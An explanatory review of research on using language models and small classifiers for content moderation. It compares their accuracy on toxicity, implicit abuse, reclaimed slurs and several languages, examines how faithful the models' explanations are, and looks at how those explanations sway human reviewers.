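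A small classifier beat both models on the real posts. The researchers fine-tuned DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, on each dataset's own labels, and it scored between 0.80 and 0.82 on new posts from the same dataset. But after training on the Twitter and Gab posts, it scored only 0.33 on constructed test sentences. A platform that already has thousands of labels may still be better off with a classifier, at least until its rules or its users' habits change.

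The accuracy of ready-made classifiers varies just as much across datasets. *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one RoBERTa classifier had an F1 of 0.91 on the tweets that Davidson and colleagues collected, but 0.69 on comments from the same YouTube, Reddit and Twitter collection that Paschalides and colleagues used. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.85 on hate speech written by language models and 0.56 on comments from that collection.

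Adding a definition doesn't reliably help. Paschalides and colleagues tested seven smaller models with and without each dataset's definition. Out of 28 comparisons, the definition clearly helped in eight, clearly hurt in eight and made no clear difference in the other 12. By contrast, GPT-3.5 did far worse without a definition, and detailed rules helped in the Bluesky experiment. The people who labelled these datasets may not have followed the written definitions very closely, in which case a model that did would score worse.

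### Has the plateau held?

Prompted models have done poorly at predicting what Reddit moderators will do. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) took 24,000 cases from the public moderation logs of 24 communities, many of them political. They gave six models each comment along with the community's name, description and rules. On cases where only human moderators had been involved and none had disagreed, all six models had a macro F1 between 0.58 and 0.61, while a coin toss would get about 0.5. GPT-5 Mini scored 0.59, slightly below the much older and smaller Llama 8B at 0.60. On cases where human moderators had overruled one another, scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.52.

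The comment alone may not contain enough information to do much better. Alipour and colleagues measured this by training a RoBERTa classifier on the cases and calculating, for each comment x and final decision y,

log₂ p(y | x) − log₂ p(y).

The first term uses the probability that the classifier assigns to the actual decision after reading the comment, and the second uses how common that decision is overall. If half of all comments are removed and the classifier gives a removed comment an 80% chance of removal, the text contributes log₂(0.8 / 0.5), or about 0.68 bits. Comments that human moderators disagreed about generally scored lower than undisputed ones. The scores depend on the classifier, and a stronger model might extract more from the same text. But some reasons for removal aren't in the text, so no model could find them there. Almost 40% of the comments in the logs were there because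 moderators had put a whole thread under review.

Toxicity ratings are hard to compare across years because the test sets differ. GPT-4 scored an F1 of 0.75 in 2023 on comments that were half toxic, while GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.76 in 2026 on a set that was only 14.6% toxic. With the same error rates, GPT-5.4-mini would score about 0.86 on an even split. GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, would score about 0.85 on the same basis, so most of the apparent improvement since 2023 probably comes from different posts and more careful labels. GPT-5.4-mini's advantage over GPT-4o-mini was about 22 fewer false alarms among 654 non-toxic posts.

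Models have become very good at clear cases. On HateCheck, a set of sentences written to test specific abilities such as recognising threats and counter-speech, GPT-6 Sol had a macro F1 of 0.98. The sentences may have been in its training data, but that is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 0.98 and the 0.68 on real comments. Real comments are messier, and people disagree about them. Before discussing their differences, the three researchers who labelled the Reddit posts about AI had an agreement score of 0.69 on the more contentious half. GPT-5.4-mini's agreement with their final labels, across both halves, was 0.72. A model that already agrees with the labels about as well as the labellers agreed with each other could improve a good deal without scoring higher on such a dataset.

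## Can they judge meaning that is not in the words?

A toxicity classifier can miss abuse that contains no abusive words and flag a slur that someone is only quoting or using affectionately. Language models ought to do better on both. Kath and colleagues say these models can reason about the intent behind a post.

*Revisiting Implicitly Abusive Language Detection* (Jaremko, Gromann and Wiegand, 2025) gives a mild example of implicit toxicity: "You are truly the best at doing nothing." The sentence is a roundabout way of calling someone lazy, but a word list would let it through because the only strong word in it is "best".

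### Reasoning before the verdict

In chain-of-thought prompting, a developer tells the model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. For this sentence, the steps might be:

1. The writer is addressing someone directly.
2. Calling someone the best at something is usually praise.
3. Doing nothing isn't an achievement, so the praise is ironic.
4. The sentence calls the person lazy, which is an insult.

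Once the model has written "an insult", it is more likely to give the verdict "toxic". For "You are truly the best at making soup", both the third step and the verdict should be different.

Developers now also train models to reason like this without a special prompt, but these models don't always do it. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-5, set to medium reasoning effort, was told to answer only yes or no to whether the comment "Stop confusing liberals with facts" was toxic. The response contained no reasoning. A platform that switches reasoning on may therefore still get a verdict without reasoning on some posts.

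Reasoning can also improve a model's verdicts while making its scores less useful. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) compared results with reasoning on and off across nine safety datasets. In one set of results, reasoning raised accuracy on six of the nine but lowered the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well scores rank toxic texts above acceptable ones, on eight. On ToxicChat, which contains messages that people sent to a chatbot, accuracy rose from 87% to 93% while the area under the curve fell from 0.972 to 0.945. One likely reason is that after arguing for a verdict, a model gives it nearly all of the probability, so its scores no longer separate doubtful cases from clear ones. That would be a problem on a forum where violations are rare, because moderators may only have time to check the highest-scoring posts.

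These were mostly tests of chatbot safety, and the evidence on social media posts is thinner. Telling GPT-3.5 to think step by step made little difference in the Reddit experiment by Kumar and colleagues. In an example from *Tool-MCoT* (2026), a model called a friendly birthday meme racist because it contained a reclaimed slur, then judged it correctly with reasoning switched on. But the model had also received a tool's analysis of the picture, which showed an athletic setting. The extra information may have helped more than the reasoning, and one hand-picked example doesn't show how often either helps.

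### Insinuation and benign mentions

Implicit hate is still much harder to detect than explicit hate, according to *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025), partly because understanding it can depend on knowledge of the world. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Go To Extremes*, tested three models that are now old: LLaMA-2-7b, Mixtral-8x7b and GPT-3.5. They used three English datasets:

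- Latent Hatred, which contains posts from Twitter (1,200 test items)
- SBIC, which contains online comments labelled for offensiveness (1,200 items)
- ToxiGen, which contains statements generated by a language model (260 items)

The researchers removed all statements with profanity and kept equal numbers of hateful and benign ones. They tried five ways of asking the question, each with six worked examples. The table gives the results for a plain yes-or-no question. The last column can be calculated from the precision, the recall and the even split.

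| Dataset | Model | Precision | Recall | Benign statements flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Hatred | GPT-3.5 | 76% | 63% | 20% |
| Latent Hatred | LLaMA-2-7b | 64% | 80% | 46% |
| Latent Hatred | Mixtral-8x7b | 58% | 83% | 61% |
| SBIC | GPT-3.5 | 90% | 77% | 8% |
| SBIC | LLaMA-2-7b | 81% | 76% | 18% |
| SBIC | Mixtral-8x7b | 58% | 99% | 70% |
| ToxiGen | GPT-3.5 | 100% | 95% | 0% |
| ToxiGen | LLaMA-2-7b | 95% | 90% | 5% |
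| ToxiGen | Mixtral-8x7b | 91% | 91% | 9% |

Mixtral flagged most of the benign statements in the first two datasets. LLaMA-2 flagged nearly half of the benign tweets in Latent Hatred, while GPT-3.5 missed more than a third of the hateful ones. All three models did well on ToxiGen.

Zhang and colleagues think the difference lies in the benign statements. Those in Latent Hatred and SBIC often mention a minority group or a sensitive subject, as in a headline about vandals targeting the home of Black women in Maryland. ToxiGen's benign statements are easier, such as one about Muslims migrating to the United States in the 19th century and another that mentions no group at all. If this explanation is right, the models were reacting to the combination of a group and an unpleasant subject, much as an older classifier reacts to a slur. RLHF may have contributed by making some models overcautious.

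This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it. ToxiGen is also smaller and machine-written, and its style may have been easier for the models. A better test would change only the group named in a sentence.

Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, did this with four recent models: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. They took 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, a set of constructed test sentences, and filled each with seven different groups. All four models had a balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on hateful and on non-hateful sentences, of at least 95% on the full test set. At first GLM seemed to over-flag statements about Black people, flagging 10.4% of the non-hateful ones, against 3.6% or less for every other group. When Wang and Song compared only sentences that were identical except for the group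 named, the excess shrank to 3.6 percentage points, and most of the other models' differences in false alarms disappeared. In these models, at least, naming a group rarely triggers a flag by itself.

One of the five prompts in the 2024 experiment is called "chain-of-thought", but the model had to answer yes or no before explaining its reasoning step by step, so the explanation couldn't affect the verdict. The prompt still cut Mixtral's false alarms on SBIC from 70% to about 23%, so its wording or its worked examples must have changed the verdicts. This is a reason for caution about any claim that reasoning improved results if the position of the reasoning in the answer isn't reported.

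### Asking narrower questions

Jaremko and colleagues got better results on one kind of implicit abuse by dividing the judgement into parts. Their largest dataset has 2,221 sentences from Twitter about gay people, Jews, Muslims or women. Earlier work had found that the abusive ones tend to make general claims about the group instead of reporting one event. They also tend to portray its members either as wrongdoers or as people who reject society's norms. The researchers asked a model about each of these features and combined the answers with a fixed rule:

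abusive = general claim AND (wrongdoers OR rejecting norms)

A claim that all women struggle with self-doubt is general, but it portrays women in neither way, so the rule does not flag it. The rule had a macro F1 of 0.86 when GPT-4 answered the questions and 0.78 when human annotators did. GPT-4 scored 0.82 when the researchers asked it directly whether each sentence was offensive.

They also used 1,797 sentences written to test for euphemistic insults and 1,000 comparisons, some of them sarcastic, such as "You are as smart as a Neanderthal." No fixed rule existed for these datasets, so they trained a small statistical model on each one, using the language model's direct verdicts and its answers about linguistic features as inputs. The table shows macro F1.

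| Dataset | GPT-4 asked directly | Best classifier using its answers | One human annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims about groups | 0.824 | 0.869 | 0.818 |
| Euphemistic insults | 0.780 | 0.795 | 0.783 |
| Comparisons | 0.759 | 0.756 | 0.776 |

The features made a clear improvement only for claims about groups. For euphemisms and comparisons, asking the model directly worked about as well, perhaps because nobody has found features that define those insults as neatly.

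Jaremko and colleagues describe their results as near-human, but the human baseline is weak. It compares one randomly chosen annotator with the majority of five, so it depends heavily on which annotator was chosen. The classifiers had also learned from the datasets' own labels. However, the datasets deliberately include benign sentences that closely resemble the abusive ones, so the models couldn't rely on simple cues.

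The sentences had no conversation around them, and crowd-workers made up the euphemisms and comparisons, so the researchers also tried ISHate, a broader collection drawn from seven datasets. Their results on it were much worse than those of earlier classifiers, but they drew no conclusion from this, partly because some labels looked wrong. For example, ISHate labels the post "88 In the end is victory" non-abusive, although 88 is a neo-Nazi code for "Heil Hitler". A model that recognizes the code and flags the post as abusive therefore gets a lower score.

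### Quotation and reclaimed slurs

Someone who quotes a hateful remark to condemn it uses the same words as the person who made it. Three of the models that Wang and Song tested had little reported trouble with this, but MiniMax flagged 27 of 173 sentences that quoted hate speech to challenge it. In its explanations, it identified the quotation but still treated the derogatory phrase as objectionable. MiniMax had apparently interpreted the context correctly and applied a stricter rule than the test's. A platform might be able to correct that by stating in its policy that users may quote hate speech to condemn it.

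Reclaimed slurs are harder to judge because the right answer can depend on who is writing. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested this with 300 English posts, most of them from Twitter or an existing hate speech dataset. A hundred posts contained the n-word, a hundred the f-word (a slur for gay men) and a hundred the b-word (a slur for women). At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post, and the majority considered the slur reclaimed in about 59% of the posts.

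The researchers tested four general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat) and four moderation systems (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard), with Perspective as an older baseline. They used a basic prompt to ask whether the slur was reclaimed or derogatory, and a longer one that added definitions of both terms. They used neither prompt with Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, relying instead on the systems' built-in outputs and counting a flag as "derogatory".

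Across the three slurs, agreement with the community's judgement ranged from -0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance. It was highest for the b-word. For the n-word, it was below zero for every system except Llama 3, which reached only 0.04. A program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation beat that, and only with the longer prompt. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post and was right 37% of the time, but its developers built it mainly to screen conversations with chatbots.

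The longer prompt raised F1 on reclaimed uses by 0.11 to 0.27 for GPT-4o, Gemma 2, Omni-Moderation and ShieldGemma, but lowered it for Llama 3 and WildChat. Chance and Chang conclude that definitions change how models justify a decision more than how they make it.

ShieldGemma's results show that a higher score can be misleading. The model estimates the probability that a text breaks a written policy. When the researchers added a sentence saying that reclaimed language is allowed, its F1 score rose from 0.45 to 0.64. The average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word, it fell by 0.15 and 0.13 respectively, so the model's leniency increased almost as much for abuse as for reclaimed use. Because most of the posts used reclaimed language, general leniency was enough to improve the score.

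The experiment has a flaw that probably makes the models look worse than they are. In the questionnaire, the human judges were asked to suppose that the author belonged to the group. The longer prompt for the models included this information, but the basic prompt didn't. This fact may explain some of the improvement, and the definitions may have added little. A fairer comparison would give people and models the same information, and a more realistic one would tell neither who the author was.

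The models in this audit date from 2024 or earlier, but newer ones still make the mistake. Of GLM-5.3-Flash's 13 false alarms on sentences about Black people in HateCheck, eight involved reclaimed slurs. More reasoning may help when the clues are in the post, such as an affectionate tone or a picture of a sports team. When the missing fact is the author's identity, a model has to guess, and so does a human moderator who sees only the text.

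### Is the stated reason the real one?

An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. In its instructions to annotators, *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) calls an explanation plausible if it picks out the words a person would have chosen to justify the label, and faithful if it picks out what influenced the model.

A model's stated reasons may be incomplete even when it writes them before the verdict. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises two earlier experiments. Turpin and colleagues found that models often justified stereotype-based answers without mentioning the feature that had influenced them. Lanham and colleagues tested whether models' answers depended on their written reasoning. The dependence varied by task and was often weaker in larger models.

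Wang and Song's templates test moderation directly. Hy4 allowed "I really can't stand women like you", and its stated reason was that the sentence expressed personal dislike of a specific individual. It flagged the same sentence about trans people as an attack on a group. If Hy4 had been applying a rule that protects only groups, it would have allowed both sentences. They differed only in the group named, which the stated reason doesn't mention.

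This happened often enough to affect error rates. Hy4 missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than identical statements about the other groups, and DeepSeek 4.4 points more often. In 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed the version about women, it denied that the sentence targeted a group or treated it as personal, yet cited protected status when it correctly flagged the same sentence about at least one other group. The researchers identified these reasons by searching for set phrases, so the exact count depends on which phrases they chose.

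Adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which names sex as a protected characteristic, didn't reliably close the gap. Hy4's gap fell to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's to 2.6, but neither change was statistically significant. The definition did have a clear effect on verdicts about immigrants, whom it doesn't mention. Hy4's excess misses for them rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points, and the reason given for some of the new misses was that the definition didn't list immigrants. This reason is probably closer to the real one, since adding the definition changed the verdicts. A platform can check its own model the same way, by changing the fact that an explanation relies on and seeing whether the verdict changes.

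The wording of an explanation can also come from the prompt. When Chance and Chang added their definitions to the prompt, models began to use words from it, such as "camaraderie" and "low opinion". "Reclamatory" became one of the most characteristic words in explanations of why a slur was *derogatory*. Explanations produced with the basic prompt had more often mentioned features of the post, such as emojis and hashtags, which would be more useful to the post's author in an appeal.

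### Do wrong explanations persuade reviewers?

A bad explanation does little harm if reviewers can recognise it as bad, which they sometimes can. In an example from *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2025), a text described the idea that science is a male endeavour as scientifically sound. One reason the small model Ministral-8B gave for calling the text non-toxic was that it made no generalisations based on gender. *From Detection to Explanation* (Di Bonaventura, Siciliani and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15 people with expertise in language models or AI ethics about explanations from small, older models. Four said that logical errors were the most common fault, and two said cultural bias.

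Larger models write better, which can make their mistakes harder to notice. Annotators for *Explain the Flag* (2026) reviewed explanations from systems built on Claude and Llama models. When a system misclassified a text, its explanation scored lower for content but was still acceptably fluent. These explanations tended to add details to justify the verdict, and some explanations exaggerated how toxic a text was.

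In *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023) measured how such explanations affect people's judgement. They chose 100 tweets, ranging from ones that all three original annotators had called hateful to ones that none had. They told GPT-3, a much older model, to explain why each tweet was hateful and, separately, why it wasn't, so it had to argue for the wrong side at least once per tweet. One tweet said that Twitter should ban Nazis before worrying about the tweet's author. When told to explain why this was hateful, GPT-3 wrote that it "downplays the severity of Nazi ideology".

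The survey had 2,400 respondents, and different people rated the tweets with and without explanations. People who saw no explanation rated the non-hateful tweets 3.16 on average on a hatefulness scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.64 among people who read an argument that the tweets were hateful and 2.73 among those who read the opposite argument. For hateful tweets, an argument that they were harmless lowered the average from 3.96 to 3.57.

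Wang and colleagues report that the explanations led people to misjudge roughly 20% of the tweets. That figure probably overstates how often the explanations persuaded people. They counted a tweet as misjudged if the majority of three people who had read an explanation disagreed with the majority of three others who hadn't. Some of those majorities would have differed without any explanation, because the people were different. The shifts in the average ratings are better evidence of persuasion, because they consistently went in the direction GPT-3 had argued for.

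Showing both arguments side by side almost eliminated the shift in average ratings. People made the fewest misjudgements when GPT-3 had argued each side step by step, but those pairs of explanations averaged 173 words, and 69 of the 300 people who rated tweets with them didn't scroll down to read everything. Someone reviewing hundreds of posts a day would probably skip even more. The respondents were also members of the public recruited online, and trained moderators may be harder to sway.

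*Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024), a study with 25 Snapchat moderators, found that structured explanations made them faster. A structured explanation has set parts, such as the abusive words and the group they target, which a moderator can check against the post more easily than a paragraph of free text. But a moderator can also save time by accepting the model's reasons without checking them. To test for this, a platform could occasionally attach a wrong explanation to a post whose correct label it knows, and count how often moderators accept the explanation.

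## Do they work equally well in other languages?

A prompted model can in principle apply a policy written in English to posts in any language it has learned. Meta claims to cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, but a model can return a verdict even in a language it handles poorly. In published tests, prompted models detect overt hate speech in many languages. They do worse in languages with little text online, where small classifiers trained on local posts often beat them.

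### How English training carries over

During pretraining, a language model uses one set of weights to predict text in every language in its training data. It converts each token into a long list of numbers and adjusts them, layer by layer, according to the surrounding tokens. A Spanish sentence and its English translation tend to have similar continuations, so the model can predict both more efficiently if it gives them similar numbers. Researchers call this a shared representation. Translated pages, names, borrowed words and posts that mix languages all help the model learn it.

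Cross-lingual transfer is when a model applies what it learned in one language to another. For example, instruction tuning with English examples might teach a model that a post comparing a group of people to vermin is hateful. If the Spanish version of the post produces nearly the same numbers inside the model, the verdict will probably be the same, even without a labelled Spanish example.

Early language models weren't good at detecting hate speech. *Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Language Models* (2021) reports that the task was difficult in all five European languages tested, and that examples in the prompt didn't help much. ChatGPT was later right nearly every time on many kinds of openly hateful sentence in 11 languages, according to *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023).

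Transfer from English weakens when a model's training data includes little text in a language, because there are fewer examples from which to learn how its words correspond to English ones. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) gives results for 14 African languages on seven tasks, including topic classification, mathematics and translation. Every model did better in English than on average in the African languages. Gemini 2.0 identified the topics of texts in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic about as well as in English, but moderation requires understanding more than the topic.

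Writing systems can also cause trouble. The program that splits text into tokens usually keeps a common English word whole, but it may split a word in a rarer script into many fragments that mean little by themselves. People may also write one language in two scripts. Tigrinya, which about 10 million people speak, mainly in Eritrea and Ethiopia, has its own script, Ge'ez. Yet Gaim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Task Benchmark for Abusive Language Detection in Low-Resource Settings*, found that about 64% of the Tigrinya YouTube comments they collected contained words in Latin letters. Users had improvised the spellings, so a model may never have seen many of them. People also switch languages mid-sentence (code-switching) and use slang that rarely appears in more formal text.

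*Unseen Harm* (Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift, 2026) measured how much a model's verdict depends on the language when the content stays the same. Each of five models labelled about 4,500 posts from five Urdu datasets as hateful, offensive or normal, translated them into English, and labelled its own translations. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its label on 15.9% of posts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 16.3% and GPT-4o on 18%. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, changed theirs on 27.3% and 31.6%.

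Only a minority of these label changes were cases of abuse missed in Urdu. GPT-4o passed the Urdu original but flagged the English translation for only 2.4% of posts, and Qwen did so for 9.9%. In the remaining cases, the model either swapped "hateful" and "offensive" or flagged the Urdu post and passed the translation. Some changes also came from poor translation. On a sample of 125 posts, the three larger models changed 12% to 15% of their labels when the English came from Google Translate, but 19% to 25% when it came from an open translation system.

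A model can also give the same verdict in both languages and be wrong both times. In the original language, all five models passed 1,216 posts that the datasets' annotators had labelled hateful. Nobody has reviewed these posts, and some of the labels may be mistakes, since the researchers found that one of the posts defended a religious minority.

Labels changed least on Urdu posts in Latin letters and on posts that mixed Urdu with English. Kara-Isitt and colleagues suggest this is because these posts share more tokens with English. That is plausible, but they had only one dataset of each kind, and the mixed one was originally labelled for emotion. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that mixed language is always harder for a model.

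### Testing one ability at a time

Each of HateCheck's constructed sentences tests a single ability, so they can show why a model fails in a particular language, which overall scores on real posts don't. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the tests from English to ten more languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Mandarin. It showed that a classifier trained on hate speech in three languages was too sensitive to key words and performed inconsistently in other languages.

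Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026), in *SEAHateCheck*, did the same for Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, starting with 655 English templates that covered 22 abilities. Language models drafted most of the translations, and native speakers corrected them. A typical template is a threat to keep attacking a group until it leaves, with a blank for the group's name. Other templates provide contrasts, such as harmless profanity in a complaint about babies who won't stop crying on a plane, to compare with profanity aimed at a protected group. A model that flags both is probably reacting to the swearing. The researchers kept a sentence only if three native speakers agreed on its label and found nothing unnatural about it, which left 13,579 sentences.

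They tested 12 models without further training. The table shows F1 for five of them.

| Model | Indonesian | Tagalog | Thai | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Gemini | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Gemma | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Pangea | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.74 |

OpenAI's o3, which newer models have since replaced, did best in every language. The lowest score was Pangea's 0.54 on Tagalog, which its developers had left out of its multilingual training. Tagalog was the hardest language for eight of the 12 models, but the four strongest did worse on Thai.

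The models were good at recognising direct threats, slurs and hateful profanity in most of the languages. They did worst on counter-speech, in which someone quotes or refers to hate to condemn it. They also had trouble when a sentence negated a hateful statement, and some missed hate when the group's name and the insult were in separate clauses. These mistakes suggest that the models were relying on hateful words without working out how they were used.

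ChatGPT made the same mistake in 2023, when its accuracy on denouncements that quoted hate ranged from 1.4% to 41% depending on the language. Three of the four recent models that Wang and Song tested in English had little reported trouble with such quotations. It is unclear whether that improvement extends to Thai or Tagalog, because the models in SEAHateCheck are older.

The translated sentences are also tidier than everyday speech, so Ng and colleagues had a language model write 19,802 more with local slang. On these, o3's F1 fell from 0.89 to 0.82 in Indonesian and from 0.83 to 0.75 in Tagalog. Slang and faulty test items probably each explain some of the drop. When native speakers checked 400 of the new sentences, only 72% met all the quality criteria. The suite doesn't test code-switching, although people in the region often mix languages, sometimes to evade moderation.

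Extra training on local posts helped most where models had been weakest. It raised Pangea's score on Tagalog from 0.54 to 0.68. But the same training cut Gemma's score on Mandarin, tested with a companion set, from 0.77 to 0.65. A developer who trains one model for a whole region therefore has to retest every language, including those in which the model already did well.

### Prompted models against local classifiers

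Ghorbanpour, Dementieva and Fraser (2025), in *Can Prompting LLMs Unlock Hate Speech Detection across Languages?*, compared prompted models with small classifiers in eight languages. They prompted four open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, which are small by current standards. For the classifiers, they fine-tuned two multilingual BERT-type models on posts from each dataset. They tested both approaches on real posts and, except in Turkish, on HateCheck sentences. The table shows the best macro F1 for each approach.

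| Language | Real posts: classifier | Real posts: prompted | HateCheck: classifier | HateCheck: prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 0.93 | 0.82 | – | – |
| Spanish | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| German | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Italian | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Portuguese | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| Arabic | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Hindi | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
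| French | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.86 |

On real posts, the classifiers led in five of the eight languages, but by more than four points only in Turkish and Spanish. The prompted models' scores are inflated because they come from the best of many combinations of model and prompt. In some cases the best prompt added a definition, while in others it told the model to act as a community moderator or to translate the post first. A platform would need labelled posts to find out which prompt works best in its language.

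On the HateCheck sentences, the prompted models scored far higher than the classifiers. The classifiers scored only about 0.25 in Arabic, Hindi and French, so they probably flagged almost nothing. If two-thirds of the sentences are hateful, as in SEAHateCheck, a program that never flags anything gets a macro F1 of 0.25. The training data may explain this. Only 11% of the French posts and 12% of the Hindi posts were hateful, so those classifiers had learned that hate is rare. The German classifier, trained on data that was 42% hateful, did much better. Paschalides and colleagues saw a similarly large drop in scores in English when they moved a small classifier from real posts to constructed sentences.

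Ghorbanpour and colleagues also measured how many labelled posts a classifier needs to match prompting. It needed 100 to 200 in Spanish, 300 to 400 in Hindi and 600 to 700 in German. These are small numbers for a platform, though matching larger language models would probably take more posts. Examples can also improve a prompt. In German, the best score rose from 0.68 with no examples to 0.78 with five that the researchers picked from the training data.

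GPT-4o, a larger model, did much worse in two Indian languages than in English. In *X-MuTeST*, Rehman, Kasu and colleagues (2026) had it classify posts without showing it examples first, and it was right on 78% in English, 65% in Telugu and 55% in Hindi. Their own classifiers, trained on each language's posts and on the words annotators had marked as hateful, reached 86%, 89% and 87%. About two-thirds of the Hindi posts in the dataset aren't hateful, so a program that never flagged anything would probably have been more accurate on them than GPT-4o.

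GPT-4o's accuracy and F1 together imply that it flagged more than half of the harmless Hindi posts. In Telugu, most of its mistakes were failures to flag hate. Weak performance in a language can therefore mean either that speakers lose acceptable posts or that they get less protection from abuse. The Telugu result may understate GPT-4o's ability, because the researchers used software to convert the posts from Latin letters into Telugu script and think its errors lowered the prompted models' scores. The classifiers had an advantage because they were trained on text with the same errors. In Hindi, a model from Mistral did better than GPT-4o, classifying 72% of posts correctly.

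Tigrinya is a harder case than Hindi because far less Tigrinya text is available for pretraining. In Gaim and colleagues' benchmark, nine native speakers labelled 13,717 YouTube comments, and the test set had 450 abusive and 450 acceptable ones. The best model was TiRoBERTa, a small classifier pretrained only on Tigrinya text, with an F1 of 86.67%. Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 79.31% with examples in the prompt and 59.20% without them, while GPT-4o scored about 72% with examples and 71% without. Llama 3.2 3B labelled 96.9% of the comments abusive, so it barely distinguished abusive comments from acceptable ones.

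TiRoBERTa's lead of more than seven points came from both its pretraining and its labelled examples. XLM-RoBERTa, a general classifier pretrained on 100 languages, scored 81% after training on the same 12,317 labelled comments, slightly better than Claude. Pretraining on Tigrinya accounts for most of the rest of TiRoBERTa's lead. The commercial models in this test are now several generations old, so the gap may have narrowed.

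Context made up for some of the difficulty with the language. Adding the video's title and a description of it raised Claude's score from 59% to 72% when Claude was given no examples. When it was given examples, the same context lowered its score by about a point, so context didn't add to the benefit of examples.

Results from other African languages are similar. Gaim and colleagues report that fine-tuned multilingual classifiers reached a macro F1 of 74.5% on AfriHate, a collection of tweets in 15 languages, which was 18 points above GPT-4o with examples in the prompt. For a language with little text online, it is therefore worth labelling a few thousand posts and comparing a classifier with current prompted models before choosing either.

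### Culture as well as language

Even a model that processes a language well can apply the wrong community's standards to a post. Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025), in *AfriHate*, give the example of "aboki", which means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. Most of the Hausa tweets they found by searching for words like this were neutral. Blocking the word would silence ordinary conversation in the north, while allowing it would miss abuse in the south. Muhammad and colleagues say that both censorship by keyword and a complete lack of moderation have occurred in the Global South.

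Native speakers who knew the local culture labelled the tweets, but even they didn't always agree. Their agreement score was 0.81 for Kinyarwanda and Zulu but only 0.46 for Somali and Tigrinya. A single accuracy target for all languages would make little sense when human agreement varies this much between them.

Some cultural differences are easy to put into a prompt. For SEAHateCheck, local experts used each country's legislation to decide which groups count as targets of hate speech. They included people living with HIV in the Philippines and Vietnam but not in Indonesia or Thailand, and age in Thailand and Vietnam but not in the Philippines. A platform can give the model a different list for each country. It's harder to write a rule for "aboki", because the model would need to know where the author and readers come from.

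Idioms can also be hard to specify in advance. In a Hindi post from X-MuTeST, the writer invites anyone who feels offended to comment, since dogs are allowed to bark. Human annotators marked the word for dogs and the expressions for taking offence and barking as abusive. GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 and a Mistral model marked only the word for dogs.

Das, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Mod-Guide*, tried to supply cultural knowledge by asking minority communities for it. They worked in Bangladesh with 11 Hindus and 11 members of the Chakma, an Indigenous people. Over a month, participants shared posts they found insensitive but members of the majority often considered harmless, and explained what was wrong with them. One post mocked people guarding Hindu temples and offered help if the idols needed breaking. A participant responded by explaining why many Hindus use images in worship. The participants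 contributed 132 examples, 53 from the Hindu group and 79 from the Chakma group.

Mod-Guide uses this collection through retrieval-augmented generation. When someone enters a post, a program searches the collection for the most similar passages and adds them to GPT-4's prompt along with the post. GPT-4 then writes feedback in Bengali, usually with advice on rewording. The communities can add or correct examples without retraining the model, and a reviewer can check which passages it received.

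Two experts, one Hindu and one Chakma, compared GPT-4's responses with and without the added text for ten randomly selected posts. The Hindu expert found most of the responses somewhat correct but considered those from GPT-4 alone shallow. One post told people who wanted the army to leave the hills, where many Indigenous people live, that they didn't know how little they knew. GPT-4 alone did not identify anything hurtful or insensitive in the post. With the community's text, it called the post potentially dismissive, which the Chakma expert found more accurate.

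Neither version caught everything. One post called Indigenous people "upojati", a term that many of them find offensive, and directed a Bengali obscenity, written in Latin letters, at Indigenous women. The model flagged "upojati" but missed the obscenity, perhaps because of the spelling or because it did not have access to the post's image.

This evaluation probably makes Mod-Guide look better than it is. The test posts came from the same collection that the program searched, so it could retrieve the community's explanation of the post it was judging. Participants had also chosen every post because they found it insensitive, so the test doesn't measure how often the program flags harmless ones. Das and colleagues showed statistically that the added text changed GPT-4's responses, but this doesn't show that the responses improved.

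In a separate test, 15 people chose the most useful of several responses the model wrote in different roles, such as teacher, mediator and judge. Preferences differed between Bengali and Indigenous participants, but the researchers found no clear difference between religious groups. With so few people, they could easily have missed a difference. The test compared roles, so it doesn't show whether the minority communities' explanations made the feedback more useful.

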